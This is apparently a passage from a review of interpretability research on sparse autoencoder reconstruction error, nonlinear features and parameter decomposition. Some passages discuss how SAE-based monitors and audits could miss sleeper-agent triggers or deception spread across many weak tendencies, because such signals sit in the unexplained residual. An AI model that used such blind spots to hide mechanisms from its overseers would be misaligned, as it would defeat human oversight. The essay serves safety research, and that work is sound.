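x·w = x̂·w + e·w, where |e·w| ≤ 3.2.

If the whole residual points along w, a probe along w would give a reading 3.2 higher on the activation than on the reconstruction. If the residual were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each would carry only about 0.05, yet the missing share would still be 10%. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise observes that equal reconstruction error does not determine which linear readouts survive. Cutting the missing share from 10% to 1% lowers the largest possible difference in the probe's reading only from 3.2 to 1.

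The percentage is also an average over inputs, so it can be low even if the SAE fails completely on rare ones. Suppose 100 tokens in a million contain a sleeper agent's trigger, and the SAE explains nothing on those tokens. If it leaves 10% unexplained on every other token, the average is still only 10.009%. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that reconstruction error is often larger on inputs unlike the training data.

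### When 99.96% explained means 67%

The usual score can also be misleading about ordinary inputs. Many language models have massive activations, enormous values in a few coordinates that occur mostly at a few token positions. These can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how well SAEs reconstruct everything else.

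SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The two figures are consistent because the variance outside that direction is only about 0.11% of the total, and a third of 0.11% is about 0.04%. Across the models tested, SAEs missed 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. These SAEs were fairly small, with four latents per dimension and 64 active at a time, so larger ones would probably do better.

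Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the output cut the hidden error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models. Massive activations therefore explain why the score looks so good, but not why SAEs miss the rest.

### What the residual might contain

A residual can have at least four sources:

- Missing features: the model represents a feature as a direction, but the dictionary has no latent for it.
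- The SAE's own errors: the encoder picks the wrong latents or gives them the wrong values, or a latent's direction is slightly off.
- Dense or nonlinear structure: the information is spread over many dimensions at once, or lies along a curve that no single latent can follow.
- Noise: the variation has no use in the model's computation.

An auditor can ignore noise, but a dangerous mechanism could depend on missing features or dense structure.

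A sparsity penalty pushes an SAE to leave out dense structure. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised decoder. If the dictionary consists of perpendicular directions and the loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ with λ = 1, the best value for each latent is its true value minus 0.5, or zero if the true value is below 0.5. A simple cue with value 3 on one latent is reduced to 2.5. A complex behaviour that puts 0.3 on each of 100 latents also has norm 3, but all of its values become zero. The dictionary already contains every direction needed to represent the behaviour, so adding latents wouldn't help. This is a toy case, but it resembles Lewis Smith's worry that a model could behave deceptively through many separate tendencies.

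There is also some evidence that part of the error is noise. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error falls as the dictionary grows, and that a curve fits this trend much better if it levels off above zero. They suggest that activations may include unstructured noise, which SAEs can hardly compress. Shi and colleagues report exponents that imply doubling the dictionary cuts the error by about 3% on pure Gaussian noise and about 16% on GPT-2 small's activations. In vision models, *Prisma* (2025) found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions sometimes lowered the model's loss, as it would if the SAE had filtered out noise. But this replacement usually makes language models worse, so the error in their reconstructions can't be only noise.

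### Predicting the residual from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for a way to tell these sources apart. They examined 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

1. They ran each model on 300 passages of text and computed the residual at about 247,000 token positions.
2. They fitted a linear map that predicts the residual vector e from the activation x, using 150,000 positions, and tested it on the others. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance, depending on the SAE.
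3. They fitted a second linear map that predicts only the residual's squared length. This one predicted between 70% and 95%.
4. They added the predicted residual to the SAE's reconstruction and measured what was still missing. They call this last part nonlinear error.

The paper summarises these results as about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. The ranges are wide, and Shi and colleagues point out that the figures for the vector are averages of the scores for separate coordinates, which differ from a share of the total variance.

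How well a linear map can predict the residual from the activation is a clue to the residual's source. Missing features tend to leave a predictable residual, while many of the SAE's own mistakes do not. Suppose a model stores "Spanish" along (1, 0) and "legal text" along (0, 1), with values s and t. If the SAE has a latent only for "Spanish", the residual is (0, t), which is a linear function of the activation (s, t). Now suppose the SAE has both latents, but the "Spanish" one returns ReLU(s − 0.5). The residual is then (s, 0) for s between 0 and 0.5 and (0.5, 0) for larger s, so no linear map predicts it exactly.

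An SAE can leave a perfectly predictable residual even when nothing is missing from its dictionary. If it shrinks every activation x by 10%, for example, the residual is 0.1x. The predicted residual would then have a cosine similarity of 1 with x. Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

The result for squared length is consistent with the same explanation. If two perpendicular features are each either off or on, with sizes 3 and 4 when on, the possible nonzero activations are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4), with squared lengths 9, 16 and 25. The dot product of each with the fixed vector (3, 4) is also 9, 16 and 25. The squared length of a residual made of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should therefore be predictable from its dot product with a fixed vector.

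### What happens as SAEs grow

Larger dictionaries reduce SAE error but do not appear to eliminate it, which suggests that missing features are not the only problem. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents. The total error followed a curve that Shi and colleagues give as 0.186 + 2.708n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents, so the fitted error approaches 0.186 as n grows. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant.

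These two trends divide the residual into three parts. The curve and the finding that linear and nonlinear error were about equal at 16,384 latents give these rough figures, as shares of the activations' variance:

| Part of the residual | 16,384 latents | About 1 million latents | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12% | 3% | Features that larger dictionaries learn |
| Remaining linear error | 3% | 3% | Dense structure |
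| Nonlinear error | 16% | 16% | Mostly the SAE's own errors |
| Total | 31% | 22% | |

On this account, even an infinitely large SAE would leave 18.6% of the variance unexplained. But that figure is extrapolated beyond any existing SAE, and it applies only at this level of sparsity. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

Larger SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If a small SAE reconstructs activations poorly on a certain kind of text, an auditor can't count on a larger one to do better.

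The evidence about where the error comes from is weaker than the evidence about its size. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to describe. That is a fairly small difference if the two parts have different origins. They also replaced the encoder with a better search for the right combination of latents. This reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, which is hard to explain if that part consists of the SAE's own errors. Those errors could still come from the dictionary's directions, which the search did not change.

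They tested the method on artificial activations with known amounts of added noise. The method estimated these amounts well when they built the activations from an SAE's latents, but failed when they used random directions instead. The three-way split therefore depends on the model's real features being arranged like the ones the SAE has already learned.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes a different source: a model stores how concepts combine as well as which concepts are present, so that "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". To test this on OpenLLaMA-3B, Claflin predicted the residual from the SAE's latents, using both weighted sums and interactions between pairs. This reduced the error by 23%, but interactions supplied only 4.5% of the correction, so if the residual contains information about combinations, the method recovered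 little of it. Weighted sums supplied the rest, and they may partly have compensated for latents the SAE had to drop, since it could use only its 250 most active latents in this comparison.

### Running a model on its reconstructions

Unexplained variance affects the model's output only if later layers use it. Researchers test this by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction as the model runs and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token.

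In the best-known result, Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, and its loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% as much compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing the activation ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. OpenAI said in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

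The damage can grow quickly when researchers replace several layers at once, as they must to explain a whole computation. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) inserted published SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B. With three SAEs, the loss was 3.55 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the correct token. With seven, it was 7.83 nats, or about 0.04%. Slightly retraining the model to work with the SAEs reduced these losses to 2.45 and 2.78. But researchers who do this are explaining a modified model, which is a problem if people use the original.

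More recent methods replace the MLPs' computations instead of the activations between layers. A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues report that when such predictions replace all of a model's MLP outputs, its top answer matches the original model's on only about 50% of prompts.

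Both parts of the residual, the linear and the nonlinear error, contribute to the damage. When Engels and colleagues restored either one, the model's performance recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. So even if the SAE causes the nonlinear error, the model's performance depends on the information that the error removes.

SAE errors also disrupt the model's output more than random changes of the same size. Claflin found that they affected output probabilities about three times as much, in line with earlier work by Wes Gurnee. Later researchers found that this difference disappears when the comparison uses changes that point from one real activation towards another. A likely explanation is that SAE errors lie along directions in which real activations vary, and the model is sensitive to those directions.

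### Error nodes in circuits

Researchers who build circuits from SAE latents usually keep the SAE's reconstruction error in the circuit as an extra component, called an error node. The circuit can then reproduce the model's behaviour exactly, because the error nodes carry whatever the latents miss, but nobody can say what those nodes represent.

Shi and colleagues recount how Marks and colleagues tested the importance of the error nodes by removing them. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject. In Pythia-70M, about 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But performance collapsed when the researchers removed the error nodes in the residual stream. Removing those in the attention modules and MLPs did less damage.

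The collapse may occur because the error nodes carry information that the task needs, such as whether the subject is plural. In that case, the circuit is missing part of the mechanism. Alternatively, the reconstructions alone may be so unlike normal activations that later layers stop working properly, whatever the error nodes contain. The circuit may then be nearly complete, but removing the error nodes would be a bad way to test it. Restoring the linear and nonlinear errors separately within a circuit might help distinguish these explanations.

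Two scores measure how much a circuit relies on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a component's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it includes only influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through any error node. If each step of a path had a 90% chance of avoiding error nodes, a four-step path would avoid them only 66% of the time.

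| Cross-layer transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues (2025), 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge* (2026), GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) | 0.617 | 0.902 |

These results come from different models and settings, so they don't show a trend. Even in the best case, about a fifth of the influence passes through components that nobody can interpret. The scores also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they leave out how the model computes those patterns. And a high score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they judged that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

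The share passing through error nodes can also jump when a model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model and applied a transcoder trained before the edit. The replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on prompts about related facts. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model didn't help. An auditor who reuses an old tool on an updated model may therefore lose the most coverage where the model has changed, but could use the drop in the score to decide where to look.

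### Small parts with large effects

A component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part, built from directions chosen for their influence on the model's output, held only 6–7% of the variance, and the other held the rest. When they swapped the small part for the corresponding part of another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the large part.

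SAEs can also devote many latents to a direction that has little effect on the model's behaviour. In work by Braun and colleagues, an SAE used 593 latents for the direction with the most variance, although changing that direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An SAE they trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for it.

Neither experiment tested whether the residual of an ordinary SAE contains the influential part, but both show that explaining 90% of the variance doesn't mean capturing 90% of what matters. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found a milder version of this mismatch in a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. Two SAEs explained clearly different amounts of variance in an early layer, but inserting either one changed the model's loss by a similar amount.

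### Which safety claims the residual affects

People who want theory first see the residual as a problem for any claim that a model doesn't represent something. An auditor who searches a dictionary for deception and finds nothing has searched only the reconstruction x̂, not the residual e. If the trends in Gemma 2 9B hold, training a bigger SAE would shrink the residual but not eliminate it. The auditor would need a separate reason to think the residual is harmless, such as the bound that Greenspan and colleagues hope to derive.

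Researchers can partly bound what an SAE leaves unexplained. For any given input, they can compute the residual e, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and its length limits how much any linear reading of the activation could differ from the same reading of the SAE's reconstruction. They can also train probes on the residual to look for concepts they already have in mind. But they have no comparable limit on the residual's effect on later, nonlinear layers, or on its size for untested inputs, and they can't use a probe to look for a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

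Pragmatic researchers instead take the same numbers as a reason to measure success on a task, since an SAE can explain 99.96% of the variance and still miss a third of the variance outside one dominant direction, and variance is a poor guide to behaviour anyway. Marks and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random latents didn't help. Although the circuit was incomplete, the people using it could check the result directly.

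The residual therefore does little to weaken claims of presence and control. A latent that detects a concept or changes a behaviour in the original model does so regardless of what the SAE has missed. But a researcher who runs the experiment on a replacement model without error nodes still has to repeat it on the original.

Claims that a monitor is reliable depend on what it reads. A linear probe on the activation itself has access to everything in x, including the residual that the SAE leaves out. This may be one reason ordinary probes did better than SAE probes in the tests by Google DeepMind's team. A monitor that reads only latents can't detect anything in the residual. Its developers could send inputs with unusually large residuals to a person or another monitor. That would catch some unfamiliar inputs, but it would miss a dangerous signal in a residual of normal size.

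## Features that are not single directions

An SAE can also miss a feature because no single latent could represent it. Researchers often call such features "nonlinear", but that word covers three different cases:

- **Multidimensional features** need several numbers instead of one. The model stores them in a small subspace, and features still add, so h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the columns of Vᵢ are the directions it uses.
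- **Curved features** have values that lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold, inside such a subspace. A linear probe can still read the coordinates of each point.
- **Features that no linear readout recovers** are present in the activation, but no dot product reveals their value. They lack what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility.

Probes and steering can still work on multidimensional and curved features if researchers use several directions together, but both can fail completely on features that no linear readout recovers.

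### The days of the week

The best-known example is both multidimensional and curved. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found a group in which the days of the week form a circle, in order, with neighbouring days 360°/7, or about 51°, apart.

A model could add days by rotating this circle. Counting from Monday as day 0, Saturday is day 5, at 257°. Adding three days rotates it by 154° to 411°, which is the same angle as 51°, where Tuesday is. If the days lay along a straight line, the model would need an extra step to turn day 8 back into day 1.

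Two ordinary features side by side also take up two dimensions, so the researchers needed a test for features that can't be split. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. A circle can't be split this way because knowing one coordinate always narrows down the other. Real data fit the definition only approximately, so the researchers scored each group of latents. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

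GPT-2 has these circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered 31 and 29 correctly, and did much better on months. The researchers therefore intervened on these two models:

1. They fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on the circle.
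2. They moved that point to a different day's position.
3. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts.

In early layers, changing only the part of the activation in the circle's plane moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about that day. For points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle. The plane therefore represents the day that the model uses, but the experiment doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating around the circle.

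### Does the model rotate the circle?

According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The researchers found that the model combines the two numbers in the MLP of layer 18. The final token had no circle for the answer at that point, and one appeared reliably only around layers 22 to 25. They also copied the relevant subspace between different kinds of prompt. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February". Copying it from a question about months into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

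Llama does use circles for the addition, but they repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of this calculation, and switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. So the model calculates with multidimensional features, but not the ones whose shape had suggested the algorithm. These results don't contradict those of Engels and colleagues, who studied two other models. But inferring an algorithm from a shape is risky, and here further causal tests exposed the mistake.

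### How an SAE cuts up a circle

Suppose an SAE has one latent for each day of the week, pointing at that day's position on a circle of radius 1. The directions for neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.62, so with a suitable scale and threshold each latent can return 1 for its own day and 0 for the rest. The SAE could instead use four latents pointing right, left, up and down, with two per axis because latents can't be negative. That dictionary is smaller, but most days need two active latents, and their total activity averages 1.27 instead of 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven separate latents.

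A list of seven latents labelled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on omits the fact that the days form a circle in order. Mendel acknowledges in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the SAE's decoder matrix contains this information, but argues that nobody can read the matrix, so it explains no more than the model's weights do.

Steering with a single latent can also go wrong. Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Adding the Wednesday direction to a Monday activation at equal strength gives (0.78, 0.97), which points at Tuesday.

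Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved features for temperature, age, colour and years in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for another changed the output smoothly, so later layers respond to positions along the curve. The researchers trained five kinds of SAE on the model. An SAE could represent a curve with a small fixed group of latents that spans its subspace, or tile the curve with latents that each cover a short stretch. All five instead used latents that covered overlapping stretches, and needed far more of them to rebuild the curve than the subspace has dimensions. For years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

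Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the disagreement between SAEs with different random seeds, since two SAEs can split the same curve into different pieces. To group the latents that belong to the same curve, they looked for latents that are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered several known curves and found a new one, for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They consider the method a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct.

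### Tokens stored by size

The clearest counterexample to the strong version of linearity, which says that all features are directions, comes from recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and have to keep the whole sequence in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained these networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and recorded its position by the magnitude of the vector.

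Suppose the two symbols are a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "abb" becomes (1, 0.11). To repeat it, the network outputs the symbol with the largest value, a, and subtracts it. That leaves (0, 0.11), so the next symbol is b, and so on. This is called an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

No linear probe can tell whether the second symbol is a:

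| Sequence | Vector | Is the second symbol a? |
|---|---|---|
| bab | (0.1, 1.01) | yes |
| abb | (1, 0.11) | no |
| aab | (1.1, 0.01) | yes |

The three points lie on a straight line with the "no" point in the middle, so a single threshold on a dot product can't separate that point from both of the others.

The researchers edited the stored vector to change chosen symbols and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence, to find out what the real networks did. They tried linear edits, which give each position or each pair of neighbouring symbols its own subspace, and an edit that scales a symbol's vector according to its position.

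| Dimensions of the stored vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, single positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear edit, neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit by size | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The edit by size also works in the largest networks, which store positions linearly, so its success alone is weak evidence against linear storage. The failure of linear edits in the small networks is stronger evidence. Linear edits worked in equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as input while repeating the sequence, so network size alone doesn't explain the failure.

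In networks with 64 dimensions, even a general nonlinear probe failed to decode the whole sequence at once. Only decoders that removed the symbols one by one succeeded, so an auditor would have needed roughly the right idea of the mechanism before looking for it.

The smaller networks probably learned onion representations because they didn't have room to give every symbol its own direction at every position. That would take nearly 300 directions, which the larger networks had room for. Csordás and colleagues suspect that language models could also run short of space, because the models store so many features in comparatively few dimensions, but the study didn't test any.

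### Are there such features in language models?

So far there is no equally clear case in a large language model. Most of the transformer counterexamples that Lee and colleagues list are circles and spirals, which lie in small subspaces. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes onion-like features to small language models as well, but the experiments it cites used only recurrent networks.

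*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies vectors that make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's first letter, and tests whether the answer can be read from the activations. In 62 of 72 combinations of model and task, a simple linear readout found the answer. In five more, only a small nonlinear probe did, and in the last five none of these methods worked. But the linear readouts were very restricted. One applied the model's own output matrix to an earlier layer, and the other could also rescale and shift each coordinate. An ordinary linear probe might have succeeded in some of the remaining ten combinations.

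A nonlinear probe also needs a control. On a task about the colours of objects, one such probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. It did at least as well on control labels, so its score was not evidence that the activations contained the colour.

### What each SAE design can detect

Multidimensional features also cause trouble for SAEs because different designs make different assumptions about shape. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that popular SAE encoders apply a linear map and then move the result to the nearest point in some permitted set, or do something closely related. Take the intermediate result (0.8, −0.5, 0.4):

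- ReLU permits any point without negative numbers, and returns (0.8, 0, 0.4).
- TopK, which keeps the k largest latents, also limits how many numbers can be nonzero. With k = 1 it returns (0.8, 0, 0).
- Sparsemax permits only non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and returns (0.7, 0, 0.3).

The permitted set determines where in activation space a latent can be active. With ReLU or its variant JumpReLU, a latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK keeps only the k most active latents, which lets it separate concepts by angle. But it uses the same number of latents for every input, whether the concept lies along a line or fills a 60-dimensional space.

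The researchers tested both weaknesses on artificial data. In the first experiment, each concept was a cluster of points in a plane, and some clusters near the origin could not be separated from the others by a straight line. They scored latents by F1, which measures how well a latent catches a concept's points while excluding others, and is 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. In the second experiment, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

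They then built an SAE without either weakness, called SpaDE. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and the encoder computes

f = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²),

where x is the activation and λ controls how sharply the latents compete. A latent is active near its prototype, so it can pick out a bounded region, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. They also scored 1 on the parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and were the most specific to single classes in the vision model DINOv2.

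The artificial data had exactly the properties SpaDE was designed for, so those experiments confirm the reasoning more than they show what works on real models. The experiments also used concepts that exclude each other, such as noun and verb or different types of object, whereas a token in a language model can involve many concepts at once. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes split one cluster into two. It would probably divide the weekday circle into patches as well. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of matching a tool to the data and don't claim that it is the best SAE. Their approach requires researchers to know something about the geometry in advance, which strengthens the case for a theory that predicts it.

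### Does widening the hypothesis make it unfalsifiable?

The weekday circle refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction. Many researchers responded by allowing features to be small subspaces or curves. If there is no limit on how many dimensions a feature can have, the revised claim is true of any network, because someone could call the whole activation one feature with thousands of dimensions.

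The version that Engels and colleagues propose doesn't go that far. It requires features to be sparse, low-dimensional and impossible to split, and their subspaces to be nearly perpendicular. They consider it stricter than the original hypothesis, which could accommodate the circle by counting its two coordinates as separate features. It can also be falsified, and to that extent the change is a refinement. In the small recurrent networks, for example, every position uses the same directions, so the positions' subspaces are nowhere near perpendicular.

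Other versions of the linear hypothesis are looser. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) counts features encoded by angle as compatible with it, as long as intensity scales linearly. Bhalla and colleagues describe activations as sums of a few points on curved surfaces, but they assume this for their theorems and don't claim that networks fit it.

Lee and colleagues propose a falsifiable wording, but researchers can still avoid refutation by choosing the feature after seeing the data. Suppose a model's activations place the days of the week on a perfect circle, and a researcher tries to read off the day's number, from 0 to 6. The best linear readout explains only 66% of the variance, because Sunday (6) and Monday (0) are neighbours on the circle but far apart as numbers. A linear readout of the day's two coordinates on the circle, however, is perfect. Since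 the result depends on which target the researcher picks, the test is meaningful only if the researcher commits to one beforehand.

If a model turns out not to represent some feature linearly, earlier experiments on that feature remain valid as observations. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the researchers who ran them can no longer cite the linearity hypothesis to justify having tried only linear tools.

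### Predicting the geometry from text

Theorists hope to replace such after-the-fact adjustments with predictions. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive circular representations from how often words occur near each other. They found that how often two months occur together, adjusted for how common each one is, depends mostly on the time between them. After this adjustment, January and March occur together about as often as June and August.

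A version with four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.2 with the opposite one:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Simple word-embedding models learn one vector per word, and in effect they store the strongest patterns in such a table, its leading eigenvectors. Apart from the pattern that is the same for all four seasons, the strongest are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with strength 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Using these two as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), up to a common scale, so the seasons lie in order on a circle. A weaker pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has strength 0.2 and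 shifts winter and summer one way along a third dimension and spring and autumn the other way.

Karkada and colleagues prove the general result for word embeddings. Concepts that repeat, such as months, form closed loops, while those with a beginning and an end, such as historical years, form open, rippled curves. The predicted shapes matched those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

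The theory also explains why the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle after all the associations between months were deleted. Words like "ski" and "beach" carry information about the season too. With enough such words, deleting the few entries that link months to each other hardly affects the strongest patterns in the huge table of word associations.

This is the kind of derivation from data that supporters of theory want, and it covers features that the original hypothesis left out. It also goes further in one respect than the existing proofs that concepts become single directions. Lee and colleagues note that those proofs apply only to a model's last layer, whereas experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. But Karkada and colleagues prove nothing about transformers, where the resemblance has only been observed, and they can't yet explain how context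 changes a word's representation. The theory also wouldn't have revealed that Llama adds months in base 10. And it starts from a concept with a known order or location, such as time or place, while nobody has found a comparable symmetry for deception.

### Letting the task choose the tool

Pragmatic researchers don't need to settle what a feature is before choosing a method. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* supports using linear methods where they work and other methods elsewhere. One linear probe is enough to detect mentions of Wednesday, since a flat boundary separates each day on the circle from the rest, but changing the day reliably requires the plane. Feucht and colleagues got good results from linear subspaces of 8 to 16 dimensions without first proving anything about how Llama stores numbers.

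This works when failure is visible. A researcher who steers from Monday towards Wednesday and gets Tuesday knows something is wrong and can try a different tool. An auditor searching along single directions for an unknown mechanism gets no such signal, and could miss a mechanism that stored information by size, as the small recurrent networks did.

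## Decomposing a model's parameters instead of its activations

The small recurrent networks stored symbols in a form that a search for directions would miss, but their weights still had to process those symbols. Some researchers therefore use parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into a sum of parts. The network needs only a few of these parts for any one input. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand what shape the network's features have.

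### Features of the data or features of the model

Activations depend on the text as well as on the model. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations in isolation will probably find features that explain the statistics of the activations. These may not be the features the model uses in its computations.

In Lewis Smith's example of coloured shapes, an SAE might describe the activations with three colours and three shapes or with nine combinations, and both descriptions fit. The next layer's weights can help show which features the model uses. If one neuron there responds to anything red and another to anything square, the model uses colour and shape separately. If a neuron's threshold is so high that only a red square activates it, the model also uses that combination.

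Heap and colleagues found readable latents in random networks, which supports the worry. But in the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an author agreed that the post's case was "not a knockdown argument".

Activations are a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and the weights turn the inputs into the outputs. A transcoder replaces those weights with another network, usually a much wider one. Even if it predicts the outputs perfectly, it may compute them differently than the original weights do.

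### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of components of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

A component can include weights from several layers. If a model uses many neurons to store the fact that the sky is blue, one component could hold all the weights involved. Removing that component should change the model's output only on prompts that need the fact.

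APD trains the components with three losses:

- Faithfulness: the components must add up to θ. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ and their sum.
- Minimality: few components should be enough for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the k highest-scoring ones, and trains them to reproduce the original output by themselves.
- Simplicity: each active component should have a low rank. A rank-one matrix reads an activation h along one direction v and writes along one direction u, turning h into (v·h)u. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of such matrices that add up to it.

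Without the third loss, a useless solution would satisfy the other two perfectly. Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, explains in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that a single component could be the whole original network. That component would be faithful, and the network would never need more than one.

The triangle of three features in a plane shows how the losses can recover features from superposition. A small network compresses three feature values x into two numbers with a matrix W, then computes ReLU(WᵀWx) to get them back. The columns of W are the three feature directions:

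| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row of W | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second row of W | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

W has rank two, so it can be split into its two rows. Feature 1 then needs only one part, but features 2 and 3 each need both, so the network needs 1.67 parts on average if each feature occurs alone equally often. W can also be split into its three columns, one for each feature. When only feature 1 is active, the readings are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0). Removing the other two columns changes the readings to (1, 0, 0), which leaves the output the same. The network now needs only one part per input, so minimality favours the columns, even though there are three of them and W has only two dimensions to store them in.

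On a trained network of this kind, APD recovered the individual features with small error. It also succeeded on a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, and on one that spread such functions over two layers. In all three cases, Braun and colleagues knew the right answer and could adjust the method until it worked.

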